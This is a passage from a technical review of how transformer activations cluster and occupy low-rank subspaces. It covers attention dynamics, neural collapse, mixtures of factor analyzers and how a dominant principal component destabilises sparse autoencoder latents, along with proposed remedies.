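where Pᵢⱼ is the attention that token i pays to token j, and V is the value matrix, which transforms a token's vector before the averaging. The theory covers a single attention head with the same weights at every layer and unlimited depth. It leaves out MLPs and normalisation, so the vectors can grow without limit, and the results describe them after a rescaling that undoes this growth.

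The value matrix V largely determines what shape the tokens form. If V is the identity, and the query and key matrices meet a positivity condition, the tokens approach the boundary of a convex polytope. From almost every starting point they end up at its corners, which are far fewer than the tokens. If V has a single largest eigenvalue that is positive, and a similar condition holds, the tokens gather on at most three parallel hyperplanes. This restricts them much less than three points would, because tokens can still differ in every direction within a hyperplane. Geshkovski and colleagues point out that without skip connections the tokens would quickly merge into one cluster.

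Gao, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, give a formula for the rank of a clustered state. They use the participation rank, a soft count of directions computed without centring. For N tokens of equal length in clusters of sizes nₐ, it is

N² / Σₐ,ᵦ nₐnᵦqₐᵦ²

where qₐᵦ is the cosine between the centres of clusters a and b. If 1,000 tokens form 500 pairs at right angles to one another, the participation rank is 500. Moving half the tokens into one large cluster and leaving 250 pairs reduces it to 4. Keeping all 500 pairs but giving every two centres a cosine of 0.9 reduces it to 1.2. In that last case the clusters differ only slightly from a shared direction, and centring restores the count to 499, which is K − 1.

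They also simulated a simplified attention model from random starting positions. When attention was spread widely, the tokens collapsed to nearly one direction. Sharper attention produced one large cluster and many small ones, and still sharper attention left only small clusters, with a participation rank proportional to the number of tokens. At intermediate sharpness, a large cluster grows because it contains more tokens and so receives more total attention. The model has no causal mask, MLPs or learned weights, but this effect suggests one way that repetition could strengthen itself.

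### What causal attention changes

In a language model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The value matrix V alone therefore determines how the first token moves. In the simplified theory, this token turns towards the leading eigenvector ξ of V or its opposite, −ξ. Karagodin and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that every later token would also end at ξ or −ξ if V has distinct positive eigenvalues.

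Nguyen, Do and colleagues proved part of this in *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026). They assume that V is symmetric with fixed eigenvectors and that the product of the query and key matrices has a particular block structure. If all earlier tokens have settled at ξ or −ξ, the next token then repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to one of those points, except on at most one path. They did not prove that it stays there. In their simulations, tokens did settle into two opposite clusters, including in a run with 64 tokens and 5,000 identical layers with random weights. They acknowledge that trained transformers are unlikely to satisfy the assumptions exactly.

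The general conjecture is false. Yi (2026), in *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart*, gives a counterexample with two tokens and a V that multiplies the first coordinate by 8 and the second by 3. The first token settles at (1, 0). Suppose the second is at (−0.8, 0.6) and gives one third of its attention to the first token and two thirds to itself. The attention output is then

⅓ (8, 0) + ⅔ (−6.4, 1.8) = (−1.6, 1.2)

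which is exactly twice the second token's own vector, so after normalisation the token stays where it is. The position is also stable. If the token moves closer to (−1, 0), it pays less attention to itself and the first token pulls it back, and if it moves the other way, its attention to itself increases and pushes it back. About 38% of random starting points ended in such off-axis positions. With three tokens, 20% of simulations ended in three separate directions.

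If the largest eigenvalue of V is repeated, however, every arrangement other than a single cluster is unstable, although Yi proves only for some cases that tokens reach that cluster from almost every starting position. The number of clusters thus depends on the queries and keys as well as the value matrix, and none of these results predicts how many clusters a trained model forms.

### Runs of a repeated token

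If a text consists of one token repeated many times, its activation matrix has rank one in exact arithmetic, or rank zero after centring. The first layer starts with identical vectors at every position, and attention takes a weighted average of identical vectors, which is the same vector whatever the weights. Rotary position encoding, the usual method in current models, doesn't alter this because it changes the attention scores but not the vectors that attention averages. MLPs and normalisation treat every position alike, so the vectors remain identical through all the layers. Every position therefore has the first token's activation, including any massive values.

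A different token at the start breaks this symmetry, but a long run of copies can largely restore it. Suppose the first token always attracts 90 times as much attention as each copy. It receives 90% of the attention after ten copies but only 8% after 1,000. Late copies therefore attend almost entirely to one another, and their activations become increasingly similar.

One of Yi's theorems describes how a token joins earlier tokens that already agree. If V has a repeated largest eigenvalue λ and the earlier tokens lie in its eigenspace, the distance to them shrinks at least as fast as a constant times e^(−sλt), from almost every starting point, where

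s = m/(m + e^(2‖A‖))

Here t is depth, m is the number of earlier tokens, and ‖A‖ measures how strongly queries and keys can favour one token over another. If ‖A‖ is 2, s rises from 0.15 for ten earlier tokens to 0.95 for 1,000, so the guaranteed rate of merging is higher for a longer run. The theorem keeps the earlier tokens fixed, as Yi notes, whereas in a real model they would still be moving.

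### Neural collapse in classifiers

Training can also create clusters. In 2020, Papyan and colleagues found that image classifiers trained well past zero error reach a very regular final state, called neural collapse. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, list its four properties for the last layer before the output:

- The variance within each class goes to zero.
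- The class means, after subtraction of the global mean, have equal lengths and equal angles between them.
- Each class mean points in the same direction as the classifier's weight vector for that class.
- The classifier chooses the class with the nearest mean.

In a fully collapsed classifier with K classes, the cosine between any two centred class means is −1/(K − 1), so three means form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. The centred activation matrix has rank K − 1, so a classifier with ten classes uses nine directions, however wide its last layer is. The tendency to collapse appears well before training is complete, as Liu and Qin found in a small image classifier whose activations moved towards the weight vectors early on.

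A language model is also a classifier, with the next token as the class. But Wu and Papyan (2024) point out in *Linguistic Collapse* that language modelling violates all four usual conditions for collapse. The right-hand column describes the small models they trained on simple children's stories.

| Usual condition | Language models trained by Wu and Papyan |
|---|---|
| No more classes than coordinates plus one | 29,233 classes and at most 1,024 coordinates |
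| Equally many examples of each class | 16,000 on average, with a standard deviation above 32,000 |
| The same input always has the same label | A comma follows "Once upon a time" in only three quarters of cases |
| Training continues past zero error | One to ten passes over the data |

Partial collapse still occurred. Larger models had less variance within classes relative to the distances between class means, and the means were spread more evenly over a sphere. But the means did not line up with the classifier's weight vectors.

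The trend with size may partly reflect how they measured it. They divide the variance within classes by the fourth power of the distance between class means, so doubling every activation cuts the result to a quarter. They also report that class means are longer in wider models, which alone would lower the measure. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, found that this kind of measure had produced a false scaling trend in an earlier version of his work.

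Abrahao also showed that one common sign of collapse, an average pairwise cosine of −1/(K − 1), appears in any K centred vectors of equal length, even random ones, because centred vectors sum to zero. Evidence of collapse therefore has to come from how much the individual cosines vary.

### How much of the variance lies between clusters?

Abrahao then split the variance of activations from just before the last layer of 14 language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. He grouped the activations by the actual next token, and grouped those tokens into ten broader categories. In 13 of the models, differences between categories accounted for 4–12% of the variance, differences between tokens in the same category for 4–13%, and differences among contexts with the same next token for the remaining 79–91%. In GPT-2 XL, differences between categories accounted for 28%. Larger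 models did not consistently show more collapse.

The class means thus account for at most about a fifth of the variance in these 13 models. They also do not limit the rank, because Abrahao's larger samples had at least 12 times as many token classes as coordinates. He argues that the remaining variance stores context that the model needs. As evidence, he reports that tokens spread out more within a category when the choice among them depends more on context. Total variance did not show this relationship.

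He also tested whether the ten categories he found with k-means were more distinct than those k-means would find in a featureless cloud, since k-means always returns as many clusters as the user requests. The real activations were only 1.1 to 1.75 times as well separated as a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance. This is a strict test, because real clusters also contribute to the covariance that the cloud copies. Still, it shows that a successful clustering of activations is weak evidence of separate groups.

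Training experiments suggest that clusters based on meaning can form early and then weaken. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each input combined one of two colours with one of four shapes, and each combination had its own label. Early in training, inputs with the same colour or shape had similar activations. With enough capacity and time, the activations for the eight labels moved towards equal distances from one another. After centring, an exact version of the early arrangement spans four directions, one for colour and three for shape, while eight equally spaced labels span seven. Neural collapse can therefore increase the number of directions spanned by the label centres while it removes variance around them.

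The weakening is only partial in real models. In the Pythia models that Abrahao followed through training, the share of variance between categories peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps and fell to 5–7% by the middle of training. It then grew by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six model sizes.

### What one global subspace can miss

PCA fits one subspace to all activations, so it can miss directions that matter in only one region. Suppose two tokens in cluster A have activations (5, 1) and (5, −1), and two in cluster B have (−4, 0) and (−6, 0). Cluster A varies vertically and cluster B horizontally. PC1 is the horizontal axis and holds 98% of the variance, but both tokens in A score 5 on it, so it doesn't distinguish them. A cluster label and one local coordinate describe each token exactly. PC1 also fails to show that (0, 0) is unusual, because the point lies on that axis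 at the mean of the data, even though it is in neither cluster.

A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) is a statistical model for data of this kind. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied it to the residual stream of language models. Each of K regions has a centre μₖ and its own small set of r directions, the columns of a matrix Wₖ. The model assumes that an activation x in region k arises as

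x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

The r local coordinates in z are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The noise ε is independent across coordinates, and each coordinate has its own noise variance, which all regions share. Unlike PCA, the model can therefore treat a coordinate that varies strongly by itself as noise instead of giving it a direction. If Ψ is the diagonal matrix of noise variances, region k has covariance WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ, and the density of all activations is

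p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x | μₖ, WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ)

where πₖ is the share of region k and N is the normal density. The responsibility of region k for an activation is its term in this sum divided by the whole sum. Within the region, the best estimate of the local coordinates is

ẑ = (I + WₖᵀΨ⁻¹Wₖ)⁻¹ WₖᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μₖ)

For example, suppose a region in the plane has centre (10, 0), a single direction W = (0, 3) and noise variance 1 in both coordinates. For the activation (10.5, 2), the estimate is ẑ = 6/10 = 0.6, and the reconstruction is (10, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 3) = (10, 1.8). The reconstruction omits the horizontal offset of 0.5 as noise and keeps 1.8 of the vertical offset of 2. If several regions share responsibility for an activation, the reconstruction is the average of their individual reconstructions, weighted by responsibility. Rotating the columns of Wₖ within their span leaves the model unchanged, so the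 individual axes have no definite meaning, although the local subspace does.

### Training and the regions it finds

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 such models on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, at about one third and two thirds of each model's depth. Each was trained on 100 million activations from The Pile, a large collection of English text and code, and had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions with ten directions per region. They set the initial centres by running K-means on 4 million activations, then used gradient descent to adjust all the parameters together to maximise the likelihood of the data. The largest Llama version has 320,000 local directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, so together they can easily span it.

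Some regions are narrow and cover one token or a fixed pattern of words. One narrow region in Llama contains the word "National", and its directions separate sports leagues from committees and from historic registers. Other regions are broad and cover a theme such as film genres, with directions for fantasy, television comedy and detective stories. A language model sorted a sample of regions into the two types, and its labels matched those of three human annotators on all 29 test cases.

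The number of narrow regions grew in both models as the total number of regions increased. Narrow regions became much more common in Gemma, while most of Llama's regions remained broad even with 32,000 in total. Gemma's activations therefore seem to cluster mainly by token and Llama's by topic. Shafran and colleagues suggest that differences in normalisation and attention design could explain this, but they did not test it.

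Themes often extend over several regions. For 61% of the 670 regions examined, at least one of the three nearest neighbours had the same theme, and all three did for 20%. This is more consistent with clusters that touch or overlap than with isolated groups, and it agrees with Abrahao's finding that activations are only slightly more clustered than a Gaussian cloud. An MFA can still be useful for a continuous cloud because it can approximate a curved surface with many small flat pieces.

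The local directions reduce the reconstruction error considerably. The table compares the mean squared error with 32,000 regions to that of k-means with the same number of centres and that of publicly available SAEs.

| Model and layer | K-means | MFA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 1.104 | 0.800 | 0.592 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 5.966 | 4.477 | 4.595 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.023 |
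| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.066 | 0.045 | 0.038 |

Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs reconstruct better in all settings, but their figures show this in only two of these four cases. The MFA does worst on activations unlike its training data, because it has to assign them to a region that fits them poorly.

### Finding and changing what a model represents

A localisation test checks whether a method can find the part of an activation that holds a particular piece of information. The tester changes that part and sees whether the model's answer changes accordingly. Shafran and colleagues tested for an entity's continent, language and country, and for the position of the correct answer in multiple-choice questions. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) and distributed alignment search (DAS) are supervised methods, which learn from examples of the information. A supervised mask also selects which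 MFA components to use. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy for Gemma, then Llama.

| Information | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 70.0 / 74.0 | 71.7 / 70.6 | 85.7 / 81.6 | 69.7 / 78.1 | 84.2 / 81.1 |
| Language | 56.0 / 57.0 | 58.9 / 56.8 | 64.0 / 67.3 | 58.0 / 63.1 | 69.7 / 69.1 |
| Country | 53.0 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 57.6 | 60.0 / 62.8 | 65.0 / 60.4 | 67.7 / 64.1 |
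| Answer position | 77.9 / 74.3 | 64.9 / 65.6 | 80.2 / 70.5 | 82.1 / 75.0 | 92.0 / 91.7 |

MFAs beat the SAEs in all eight comparisons. However, these were separate, smaller MFAs with 25 to 250 regions, trained on the benchmark's own training data, and the reported scores are for the best settings tried. Some of the advantage could come from this closer fit to the task.

Steering experiments test whether adjusting an activation can make the model write about a chosen concept. With an MFA, the researcher moves the activation x part of the way towards a region's centre, to (1 − α)x + αμₖ. With an SAE, the researcher adds a multiple of one latent's direction. Shafran and colleagues tried 15 strengths for each of 250 centres or latents, and had a language model score the resulting text for fluency and for how well it matched the concept. The MFA's median score was roughly twice the SAEs' in Gemma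 and about a third higher in Llama, though the MFA did not score well at Llama's layer 8. Using more regions did not consistently improve the results.

The absolute scores were low. In a preliminary test at Gemma's layer 18, the MFA averaged 0.24 and the SAE 0.195, on a scale from 0 to 2. The MFA's text was also slightly less fluent on average, and prompting the model to discuss the concept worked better than either method. When the researchers added a multiple of the centre instead of moving towards it, the MFA's score fell to 0.124. This supports their view that a centre is a location in activation space and does not work well as a direction.

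### Are many local subspaces better than one?

Shafran and colleagues also fitted a single global factor model with as many directions as one region of the MFA, to test whether the regions themselves help. The global model matched the MFA on continent, language and country. On answer position, it reached only about 35% in both language models, compared with 80.2% and 70.5% for the MFA.

The results for continent and the other facts follow from the small number of directions their centres need. Using only the MFA's centres gave almost the same accuracy on these tasks in Gemma, so the region alone contains the relevant information. Centres for seven continents, for example, need at most six directions, so one small global subspace can hold them.

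Answer position depends on variation inside regions, since using only the centres reduced Gemma's accuracy from 80% to 39%. But PCA, which also uses global directions, scored 77.9% in Gemma and 74.3% in Llama, where it beat the MFA. The global factor model's failure therefore shows that a single subspace with only 25 or 50 directions is too small for this task, not that global directions cannot capture the information.

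## How does low-rank structure affect sparse autoencoders?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn features beyond a single small subspace, but it has to reconstruct the whole activation, including any low-rank part, which a sparse code can represent poorly. This problem is worst in models with massive activations, where one direction accounts for nearly all the variance.

### The most important latents change between runs

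Delisle and Tan trained several copies of the same SAE on a middle layer of each of their ten models. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and usually the order of the data. They trained each SAE on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, with four times as many latents as activation coordinates and 64 latents active per token.

A latent counts as shared if its direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the direction of a latent in another copy of the SAE. To measure a latent's importance, Delisle and Tan ran the language model on the SAE's reconstruction, set that latent's score to zero and recorded how much the loss rose.

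In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, the most important latents were less reproducible than randomly chosen ones. On average, 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no counterpart in another copy of the autoencoder, compared with 19 to 27 expected in a random 50. This is the reverse of what one would expect, since the model and the data ought to determine important latents most strongly. Across all models, the fraction of the top 50 that recurred had a correlation of −0.93 with the share of variance explained by the first principal component (PC1). In the two Gemma models, where PC1 explains the least variance, 87% and 92% of the top 50 recurred.

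The unstable latents are the ones that partly point along PC1. Latents almost perpendicular to PC1 recurred at the normal rate for the dictionary. But each model had between 38 and 106 latents with intermediate alignment, about 1% of the latents in use, and at most 2.6% of the intermediate latents recurred. Delisle and Tan call the intermediate latents tiles because together they cover PC1. Half of the dictionaries also contained one or two latents that pointed almost exactly along PC1, and these recurred in every run.

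### Why a rank-one signal has no unique sparse code

In an SAE of this kind, every latent has a direction of length 1 and a score that cannot be negative. Suppose the signal to reconstruct is (12, 0, 0). One latent with direction (1, 0, 0) and a score of 12 does it exactly. So do two latents with a score of 10 each:

10 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 10 × (0.6, −0.8, 0) = (12, 0, 0)

Another training run could learn (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) instead. Each of these latents has a cosine of only 0.36 with each latent of the other pair, so the two runs would appear to share no latents when compared, although both pairs represent the same signal perfectly.

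Delisle and Tan prove in general that if an SAE may use at least two latents per token, infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct a rank-one signal with zero error. Some of these SAEs have directions that are arbitrarily close to perpendicular to one another. TopK limits how many latents are active but not how large their scores are, so for an isolated rank-one signal the training objective does not favour any of these solutions over the others.

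The example also shows why tiles look important. Deleting one latent of the first pair causes an error of length 10, almost as much as the 12 from deleting both. Most of that error lies along the second axis, where the signal is zero because the two latents cancelled each other. If the pair were (0.28, 0.96, 0) and (0.28, −0.96, 0), each latent's score would be 21.4, and deleting one would cause a larger error than deleting both.

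Delisle and Tan found the same effect in trained SAEs. In four of the affected models, they deleted only the part of each top latent's contribution that is perpendicular to PC1. This left the reconstruction of PC1 intact but still produced 88–100% of the damage from deleting the whole latent. Removing PC1 did more of the damage when they deleted latents as a group. In Qwen-2.5-7B, deleting the top 50 together raised the loss by 5.7, compared with 4.4 for deleting only their contributions along PC1 and 2.0 for deleting only the perpendicular parts. Deleting a single latent therefore hurts the model mainly because the perpendicular parts no longer cancel, while deleting the group also removes PC1, which the model needs.

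Part of the instability comes from setting scores to zero. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced a latent's non-zero scores with other non-zero scores from its usual range, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred without any correction, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did.

### How 99.96% explained variance can leave a third unexplained

The usual measure of an SAE's accuracy is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance. Any error vector splits into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, and by Pythagoras their squared lengths add up. If PC1 holds a share w₁ of the total variance V, then

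FVU_total = (squared error along PC1)/V + (squared error outside PC1)/V

PC1 has variance w₁V, so the first term is w₁ times the fraction of PC1's own variance that is unexplained. The content variance is (1 − w₁)V, which gives the second term in the same way:

FVU_total = w₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · FVU_content

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, and the first term makes up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping it leaves

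FVU_content ≈ FVU_total / (1 − w₁)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 accounts for 99.888% of the variance on the test text (w₁), leaving a fraction of 0.00112 outside it. The SAE has a total FVU of 0.00037, so it explains 99.96% of the variance. Dividing 0.00037 by 0.00112 gives 0.33, so the SAE misses a third of the variance outside PC1. An SAE that perfectly reconstructed only PC1 would still explain 99.89% of the total variance.

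How much this affects public SAEs depends on how the activations were prepared. In Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two large collections of SAEs, the content FVU is typically only 2–5% higher than the total FVU. In Gemma Scope 2, it is about twice the total. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 rescale every activation to the same length. For one of them, the ratio of content to total FVU is 1.03 on the rescaled activations but 10.9 on the original ones. Qwen Scope was trained without extremely long activations. At the early and middle layers tested, its ratio is between 92 and 220 on all tokens, but about 1.03 when the longest 0.8% of activations are excluded.

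### Removing PC1 or penalising large scores

Delisle and Tan address this problem directly with what they call a bypass. They subtract each activation's component along PC1, train the SAE on the remainder and add the component back to the reconstruction. The language model still receives the PC1 signal it depends on, but the SAE no longer has to represent it.

| Model | Variance explained, standard SAE | Content variance unexplained, standard → bypass | Top 50 latents shared, standard → bypass |
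|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.6% | 14.1% → 13.7% | 5.5% → 73.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 99.1% | 22.7% → 22.3% | 6.0% → 92.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2% | 25.5% → 24.3% | 39.5% → 94.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.96% | 33.0% → 21.8% | 6.0% → 99.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.3% | 20.8% → 20.6% | 87.0% → 93.5% |

The bypass greatly improves reproducibility wherever PC1 dominates, but it greatly improves accuracy only in Qwen. Inserting the autoencoder's reconstruction into Qwen raised the model's loss by 0.065 with the bypass and by 0.115 without it.

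The bypass probably helps by freeing latents to represent other directions. On tokens with very long activations, standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 latents on directions partly aligned with PC1. But the bypass uses one extra number per token, the score on PC1. When Delisle and Tan cut the latents to 63 to compensate, 68–80% of the improvement remained in three models and 99% in Qwen.

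Removing components beyond PC1 adds little sharing. In Pythia-160M, removing PC1 alone raised sharing among the top 50 from 4% to 86%, and removing the first 50 components raised it to 84%. At the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 explains only 11% of the variance, 96% of the top 50 recurred without any bypass.

A penalty on the size of the scores also works. Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty, β times the sum of the scores, to the training objective. In the example above, the single aligned latent has a total score of 12 and the pair has 20, so the penalty is lower for the aligned latent. In GPT-2, a β of 0.3 raised sharing among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active latents and the content error changed by less than 1%.

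But PC1 did not shrink to a single latent, although the example suggests it would. The number of partly aligned latents rose from 65 to about 1,300 per run, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. However, 72% of them now recurred, compared with 3% before. The strength of the penalty, β, also matters. In Pythia-1.4B, a β of 10 left only eight active latents per token and more than doubled the content error.

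Someone with an existing SAE can get much of the benefit without retraining it by leaving PC1-aligned latents out of the ranking. This excludes 0.7–3.9% of the latents in use, and 77.5–96% of the resulting top 50 recur.

### The instability that remains

Even after the bypass, only 44–68% of all latents recurred in another run, so the dictionary as a whole is still not reproducible. In GPT-2, the share fell slightly, from 47% to 44%. PC1 explains why the top of the ranking is unstable, but most of the latents that fail to recur are only weakly related to it. SAEs that use an L1 penalty instead of TopK are more consistent, with 69–85% of all latents shared.

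Reproducible latents are not always more useful either. Delisle and Tan had one language model describe a latent and another predict from the description where the latent would be active. For the most important latents in Pythia-1.4B, the bypass raised the AUROC of these predictions from 0.55 to 0.73. In Llama-3.1-8B, the bypass lowered it from 0.84 to 0.74, perhaps because Llama's tiles are active almost only on the start token, which is easy to describe. With the bypass, simple classifiers using 20 latents gained or lost less than one percentage point on average.

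Another test involved editing five latents from the top 50 to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are". Editing latents from the standard ranking never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. Editing latents from the bypass worked in 37.5% of cases in Pythia-1.4B, but only 7% in GPT-2 and 2% in Qwen.

### A linear path beside the autoencoder

The bypass is a linear path of rank one, fixed before training. A wider, learned path is the subject of Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they added a small linear module that compresses each activation to 24 numbers and expands them again, so that the SAE has to reconstruct only the rest:

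x̂ = ABx + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ + constant

Here B has 24 rows, A has 24 columns, and zⱼ and dⱼ are the score and direction of latent j. The path has to be narrow because a path as wide as the activation could copy the whole activation, leaving nothing for the dictionary to reconstruct.

The path removed up to 84% of dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens. At the same sparsity, it also improved classifiers that use only a few latents. Deng and colleagues report that the path absorbed the top principal components and the outlier coordinates.

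Removing this component multiplied the model's loss by 7.5, while deleting the 787 latents most closely aligned with it multiplied the loss by only 2.9. A sparse dictionary therefore seems to spread the same information over many latents. Topic information shows a similar pattern. Deleting 2,048 topic-related latents barely changed how accurately exam questions were classified by subject, whereas removing the dense component reduced accuracy from 98.7% to chance.

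The drop to chance suggests that the dense component holds more than massive activations. It does not show that the other directions contain no information about the topic, because removing a strong component can also move activations outside the range that a classifier learned from. In Delisle and Tan's tests on the same model, topic, sentiment and emotion classifiers averaged 86.0% accuracy with PC1 removed and 39.7%, close to guessing, with PC1 alone.

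### Does high variance mean high importance?

Deng and colleagues also removed the top 24 principal components. These span nearly the same subspace as the path's component, but removing them multiplied the loss by 2.8, far less than 7.5. No other 24 directions contain more variance, so the amount of variance removed cannot explain the difference.

The two methods may differ because they favour different kinds of direction. Suppose activations have the value 10 along one direction on 1% of tokens and zero elsewhere, and either 0.9 or −0.9 along another direction on every token. The variances are 0.99 and 0.81, so PCA ranks the rare direction first. A dictionary can represent the rare direction with one latent that is seldom active, but the other direction takes up one active latent on every token. Reconstruction therefore improves more if the linear path represents the second direction. The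 linear path is also a more natural place for information needed on every token.

However, the comparison may not be quite fair. A learned linear path need not be a projection, so subtracting its output could remove too little or too much of a signal.

Delisle and Tan's deletions of the second principal component also show a weak link between variance and importance. Deleting it raised GPT-2's loss from 3.93 to 4.22, barely changed Qwen-2.5-7B's, and lowered Gemma-2-9B's from 2.76 to 2.67.

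An alternative is to choose directions by their effect on later layers, as Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, do. They use the average Jacobian,

J = average of ∂(final activation) / ∂(activation at this layer)

taken over many prompts and token positions. The right singular vectors of J with the largest singular values are the directions in which a small change has the greatest average effect on the final layer. In Gemma-2-2B, they kept 1,536 of the 2,304 directions. Classifiers limited to a few coordinates then did better on the benchmark SAEBench than with the original activations.

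Training SAEs on these projected activations helped only slightly when the classifiers could use very few latents, and didn't help when they could use more. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues leave open how best to combine projection and SAE training. Averaging can also hide a direction that the model depends on. If the direction raises an output in some contexts and lowers it in others, these effects can cancel in J.

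### Are dense latents features in their own right?

Deng and colleagues see dense latents as a sign that the SAE is representing something unsuited to a sparse code. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that these latents are meaningful. They call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens, and they mainly study public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

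They first tested whether dense latents are an accident of training. At layer 25, they removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents and trained a new SAE on the remaining activations, which developed very few dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as before. Longer training did not reduce their number. The dense latents therefore reflect something in the activations, but Deng and colleagues' account also predicts this result.

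Most dense latents also come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Since a latent's score cannot be negative, an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Sun and colleagues multiply the cosine between two latents' encoder directions by the cosine between their decoder directions, which gives a product near 1 for an opposite pair. Most latents that are active on over 30% of tokens have a partner with a product above 0.9. This supports using a linear path, which can represent the same line with one signed number.

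The better argument for keeping dense latents is that many of them have a recognisable role:

- **Position.** Some follow the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text.
- **Initial letters.** Near the output, some raise or lower the scores of all tokens that begin with a certain letter. One is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R.
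- **Confidence.** Some lie in directions that the final output matrix almost ignores. Removing one such pair made the model's predictions more confident. The effect was much smaller when the researchers froze the scaling in the final normalisation, so the model seems to use this direction to adjust the size of all its outputs.
- **Current topic.** In the middle layers, some pairs stay active over long stretches of text and switch when the subject changes.

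The last group is the hardest to interpret. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one latent of a pair and had a language model judge whether the new text resembled passages where that latent had been active. For the pairs that responded best, 2–5% of the judgements were unclear when the passages came from the same context, compared with 53–80% when they came from other contexts. These latents seem to represent whatever the current subject is, so a fixed description would not capture what they do.

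These examples suggest that dense directions are not just noise, though they do not show that a sparse dictionary represents them well. A linear path also has a disadvantage, because its 24 internal coordinates, like the local directions in a mixture of factor analyzers, have no definite meaning individually. A latent that clearly stands for the letter R would be absorbed into a 24-dimensional subspace that someone would have to interpret separately.

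Some dense latents result from a loose sparsity limit. Gao and colleagues found that SAEs for GPT-2 small developed many dense latents starting at about 256 active latents per token, and especially at 512. The activations have only 768 coordinates, so an SAE that can use 512 directions at once can reconstruct them nearly as well by learning something like principal components. The latents in these SAEs were also noticeably less interpretable.

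### Errors that a linear map can predict

Any dense structure that an SAE fails to represent ends up in its reconstruction error. If an SAE missed a direction u completely and got everything else right, its error would be (u · x)u, a linear function of the activation x. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) looked for such errors by fitting a linear map from activations to the error vectors of public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The map was fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on 97,000 others.

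The map explained about half of the variance in the error, with a range of 15–72% depending on the SAE. A linear function predicted the squared length of the error even better, explaining 70–95% of its variance. Engels and colleagues used only tokens after position 200, so massive activations on the first token cannot be responsible. They also ruled out uniform shrinkage as the main cause. (An SAE that returned 90% of every activation would have a perfectly linear error without missing any direction.)

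They conclude that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. But the fitted map can have full rank, so a path with 24 directions might not capture the missing part. The error was also less predictable for larger dictionaries, which suggests that some of it consists of ordinary sparse directions that don't fit in a small dictionary.

The part of the error that no linear map predicts may be harder to remove, since neither a larger dictionary nor a linear path is likely to recover it. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, its size stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew with the number of active latents held fixed. New SAEs trained on this part reconstructed it poorly and had less interpretable latents. The error in this part also raised the model's loss in proportion to its size, so it contains something the model uses.

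### Dead latents in attention outputs

Low rank can also leave much of a dictionary unused. Wang and colleagues call a latent dead if it is never active in 10 million tokens. They used SAEs with 32,768 latents, 64 of them active per token, to compare Llama-3.1-8B's attention outputs with its residual stream, which has a much higher effective rank.

| Layer | Dead latents, attention output | Dead latents, residual stream |
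|---|---|---|
| 7 | 75.7% | 0.06% |
| 15 | 54.7% | 8.0% |
| 23 | 56.7% | 0.09% |

Effective rank is not the only factor that affects how many latents are dead. The attention output has a higher effective rank at layer 23 than at layer 15, but its sparse autoencoder has slightly more dead latents at layer 23. Wang and colleagues say the causal mechanism is unresolved.

Some latents may stay inactive because their starting directions are random. If activations vary mainly within 768 of 4,096 dimensions, on average only 19% of a random direction's squared length lies in that subspace. Latents that turn towards the subspace early in training get higher scores than the others. TopK sets the lower scores to zero, so the other latents receive no gradient from the reconstruction error and cannot catch up.

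Wang and colleagues' remedy, active subspace initialization, starts every latent inside the subspace:

1. Compute the SVD of a sample of activations, and put the leading 768 right singular vectors in a matrix V.
2. Choose random directions for the decoder, as the rows of a matrix W.
3. Replace W with WVVᵀ, which projects every direction onto the subspace.
4. Use the transpose of the result as the encoder.

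This method changes only the latents' starting point, and training can move them out of the subspace again. At layer 15, with 50 active latents per token, Wang and colleagues compared the method with standard training and with an auxiliary loss, an extra training term that encourages the SAE to use its dead latents.

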